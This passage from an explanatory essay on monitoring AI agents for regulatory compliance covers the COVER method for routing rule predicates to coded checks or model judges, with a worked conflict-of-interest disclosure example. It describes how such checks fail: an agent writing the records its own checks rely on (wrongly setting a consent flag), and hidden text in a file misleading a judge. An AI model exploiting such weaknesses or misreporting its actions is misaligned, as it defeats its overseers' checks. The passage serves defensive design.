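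In 29 of the 30 errors, the models labelled a mechanical predicate a judgement. The longer instructions seem to have made all four models default to "judgement" when a predicate was unclear, so they can agree on a label even when it is wrong. Defaulting to "judgement" is fairly safe, but it loses much of the saving that tripwires are meant to provide.

The choice of worked examples also affected the result. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, the models agreed unanimously on a partly different set of predicates, and their answers were correct for 76% of that set. On the agent's rules, the longer instructions removed 12 disagreements and created 12 new ones.

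Rhodes points out that psychiatrists had a similar experience. They wrote more specific diagnostic criteria so that doctors would agree more often, and critics replied that doctors can agree on a diagnosis that isn't valid.

### How COVER tests a check

Rhodes proposes a remedy called COVER ("corroborate, then verify"). Predicates that every model classifies as mechanical become candidates, and software then tests a coded check for each one.

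Requiring all the models to agree works well on its own when their biases differ. On regulatory text, 97% of the predicates that all four models called mechanical really were, but the models unanimously identified only 21% of the mechanical predicates. On the agent's rules, where all the models tended to call too many predicates mechanical, precision fell to 83%. The Policy→Tests pipeline relied on one model to tag rules as testable, so it had no second model to check that model's bias.

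Rhodes first tried to verify the nominations by comparing each coded check with a model judge, and counted a predicate as mechanical if the two gave the same verdicts on new cases. This failed on the AI Act, where the share of truly mechanical predicates showed no clear trend as agreement between the code and the judge rose from 30% to 77%. Code can reproduce a judge's verdicts even when the question isn't mechanical. For instance, if a judge passes every disclosure, code that always returns "yes" will match it perfectly.

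COVER therefore tests how the check behaves. A model writes a check with two parts, a list of facts to find in the agent's record and a fixed rule for combining them. For the disclosure deadline, the facts are the date when the firm discovered the conflict and the date when it sent the disclosure, and the rule counts the business days between them. The check then has to pass four tests:

- **Structure.** The check can't just ask for the answer. A check whose only fact is "the conflict is material: yes or no" has left the whole judgement to whoever fills in that fact.
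- **Source.** The facts must come from records that the agent cannot write.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing a fact must be able to change the verdict. If the software moves the sending date from the second business day to the fifth, a pass should become a failure.
- **Stability.** The verdict must usually stay the same when software rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If a check fails any of these tests or stops with an error, COVER sends the predicate to a judge. COVER can also test predicates that the models did not nominate, if there is money left.

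### Records the agent cannot write

One of the credit agent's rules is "MUST NOT set customer_consent_logged=True without explicit consent". The agent sets this field itself, so a deterministic check that the field is true before the agent goes ahead would establish only that the agent had recorded consent, not that the customer had given it. If the agent recorded consent wrongly, the action would pass even if the check had no bugs.

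The Cedar rule that accepted "patient care" in a purpose field had the same weakness, because the agent typed the purpose. A better check for consent would use a record from another system, such as a log from the bank's website showing that the customer ticked a box. The agent must not be able to edit that log or tick the box itself. If customers give consent in conversation, an independent recording can prove what they said, but somebody still has to judge whether "sure, whatever you think" was explicit consent.

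Human assessors need similar protection from evidence that a company has prepared for them. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, lets its assessors use screenshots and other static output only to examine the process that produced them (*Persistent Validation and Assessment*).

### How well COVER worked

Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates, 49 of which counted as mechanical.

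| Method | Predicates sent to code | Judgements wrongly sent to code | Precision | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four models agree | 53 | 9 | 83.0% | 72.6% |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% | 56.2% |
| COVER | 20 | 3 | 85.0% | 27.4% |

COVER was barely more precise than unanimous voting, and one more error would have cut its precision to 80%. It rejected five of the seven judgements that the unanimous models had wrongly nominated, but also many predicates that code could have handled. Rhodes had hoped for better precision than unanimous voting at a similar saving, and acknowledges that COVER did not achieve this.

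A judgement can pass the tests if it is recorded as a fact. One check used a field called "agent_gave_restructuring_advice", which a model filled in after reading the conversation. Deciding whether a remark amounted to advice takes judgement, but the model gave the same answer each time, so the field looked reliable. Rhodes tried to detect such cases by having a model extract every fact five times, but the consistency of the model's answers distinguished judgements from mechanical predicates no better than chance.

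The tests also can't show that a check covers the whole predicate. One of the agent's obligations had three parts, and the code checked only one of them. Someone has to compare the code with the original rule to find such gaps.

Rhodes generated the 36 agent records used in these tests, and real records may be messier. This is too little data, from only one agent, to establish that COVER sorts better than a vote. The requirement for independent records is better supported, because a false entry by the agent defeats any check that relies on it, whatever the error rates.

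### Whether the boundary is ambiguous

The models may have disagreed because many predicates are neither clearly mechanical nor clearly judgements. Rhodes argues against this explanation, on the grounds that real ambiguity would have led to hedged answers, but the models gave confident and opposite ones. However, the models were instructed not to hedge, so their confidence is only weak evidence against ambiguity.

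Rhodes also found that labels changed when software added neutral wording around a predicate. Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested predicates and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. This makes a single model's label unreliable, but the contested predicates may still be ambiguous, since small changes of wording could easily change a model's label on a borderline case. Llama was at least as stable on the contested predicates as on the clear ones.

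People disagree on a similar task. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, had twenty law students mark the open-textured words in European laws on data protection and human rights. The students were paired, and both members of a pair read the same articles. When they worked separately, their average kappa was 0.24, near the bottom of the models' range. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had marked and could add them, and kappa rose to 0.70. This second round could only increase agreement, so the rise may partly reflect deference. Guitton and colleagues think the students considered the words properly, because the mix of reasons they gave hardly changed.

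Some of that disagreement is easy to resolve. The students' final list included "month", which can mean anything from 28 to 31 days. A lawyer can decide once how to count a month, and a fixed rule can then apply that definition, but no such convention would settle what "fair" means.

A firm can measure how far a predicate leaves room for disagreement by having several people apply it to the same cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score each case as

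d = 4x(1 − x),

where *x* is the average answer, with 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "prohibited". If ten lawyers all agree, *d* is 0. If nine agree and one dissents, it is 0.36, and if they split evenly, it is 1. The average over all the cases is the text's ambiguity score. The cases need to include hard ones, because lawyers may all agree that an adviser's half-share in a company is material and still disagree about a holding worth $5,000.

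Dong and colleagues also tested policies that sounded clear but that readers disagreed about, and policies that sounded vague but that readers agreed on. Models failed to distinguish the two groups when they rated each policy's ambiguity, but succeeded when they played different readers and applied the policies to cases. This supports Rhodes's view that a model's assessment of a rule is a poor guide to what happens when people apply it.

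Rhodes concedes that some predicates have no correct label, and argues that a confident label from one model is meaningless for those predicates. In either case, a firm shouldn't let one model decide which predicates need a judge.

### Sorting in advance

Rhodes mainly considers agents that sort predicates while they work. But whether a predicate needs a judge depends on the predicate and the available records, not on the particular case, so a firm can sort each predicate once and store the result. This matters because US federal regulations contain more than a million binding restrictions, and a single firm may be subject to thousands.

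This is a manageable amount of work. If a lawyer and an engineer spend five minutes together on each predicate, they can sort the 175 from the AI Act in about 15 hours. At the same pace, 5,000 predicates would take a little over ten working weeks. Models can reduce this time by labelling the predicates first, so the pair can spend most of their time on the ones the models disagree on. The pair should still check a sample of the unanimous labels, since the models sometimes agreed on a wrong label.

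The lawyer is there to recognise legal standards that look like plain facts. In the bankruptcy experiment, every mixed team noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, and no programmer-only team did. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* that organisations need to interpret the law before they design ways to comply with it. The engineer knows which system writes each record and whether the agent can change it.

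Having more people list open-textured words may add little. Two law students and two researchers made a separate list for Guitton and colleagues, and it flagged largely the same clauses as the twenty students' list (kappa = 0.75).

FedRAMP already requires something similar for cloud security. Its *Key Security Indicators* tells providers to record, for each security goal, the criteria for passing, the resources they will check, and which checks are automatic. Providers must run the automatic checks every few days and the others at least every three months. Assessors must document where they used measurements and where they relied on expert judgement. FedRAMP adds that experienced engineering and product teams led the most successful organisations in its pilot. That makes sense for security, because engineers understand the goals, but they are less likely to know what securities law treats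 as material.

### A sorting record for one requirement

Suppose the full requirement says that a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest to the client within three business days of discovering it. An AI agent recommends investments and drafts the disclosures. A lawyer and an engineer might record the following:

| Predicate | Evidence | Kind of check | Owner | Escalation route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
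| The firm has a financial interest in the recommended product | Holdings data from the firm's custodian bank; commission records from its accounts | Tripwire | Engineer | Missing or outdated data goes to the compliance officer |
| The interest is material | Size of the interest, the recommendation and the client's file | Model-based judge | Lawyer | The lawyer reviews every "not material" verdict above a set value, and a random sample of the rest |
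| The firm sent the client a message that explains the interest | The mail server's copy of the message | Model-based judge | Lawyer | A "no" or unclear verdict goes to a supervisor the same day |
| The firm sent it within three business days of discovery | The mail server's timestamp, the date the interest first appeared in the firm's data, and a calendar of business days | Tripwire | Engineer | The supervisor gets an alert after two days; the lawyer settles disputes about the discovery date |

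The firm violates the requirement if

interest and material and not (explained and on time).

The agent can't write any of the records that the tripwires use. Under the second predicate, a verdict of "not material" ends the firm's duty to disclose. A wrong verdict leaves the client uninformed, so the lawyer reviews some of these verdicts even when the judge is confident. Escalating only uncertain cases would repeat the mistake of the cascade that passed misleading crypto promotions. The value that triggers a review is a crude proxy for materiality, but it determines only who looks at the case, not whether the firm complied.

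The firm could avoid deciding which interests are material by disclosing all of them. This is like showing the AI notice to every chatbot user, except that a client who receives forty trivial disclosures may miss the serious one.

Each judge should get one narrow question and only the evidence needed to answer it. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Fixed rules let the agent read only that file and send only one email, to Alice's address. A judge then compares the email with the file. If hidden text in the file causes the judge to make a mistake, the summary may be wrong, but the agent can still send it only to Alice. The firm could also use fixed rules to let the agent send disclosures only to the client concerned, whatever a judge concludes about their content.

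Writing down the evidence also exposes gaps in it. The holdings data won't show that an adviser's brother runs the recommended company. The firm could ask its staff to declare such connections, but the adviser would fill in the form, just as the credit agent filled in the consent field. The lawyer might therefore add a fifth predicate for personal connections, with spot checks against company registers.

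The record should also list clauses that nobody has automated. In *NOMOS*, a judge that read the full policy flagged 14 actions that the coded checks had passed because nobody had coded the relevant clauses. Without a row for each clause, a firm can mistake passing the coded checks for complying with the whole policy.

Someone other than the engineer who wrote the tripwires should test them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends independently written scenarios and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately adds errors to the code to see whether the existing tests catch them. For the deadline, a tester might change three days to four or count a public holiday as a business day. If every test still passes after such a change, the tests are too weak.

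The lawyer and engineer also need to revisit the record when the law or the firm's systems change. If advisers start sending disclosures through a chat app, the mail server will no longer have a copy, and the check will report every disclosure as missing. Somebody might stop these false reports by letting the agent log that it sent a disclosure, but the check would then rely on the agent's own account.
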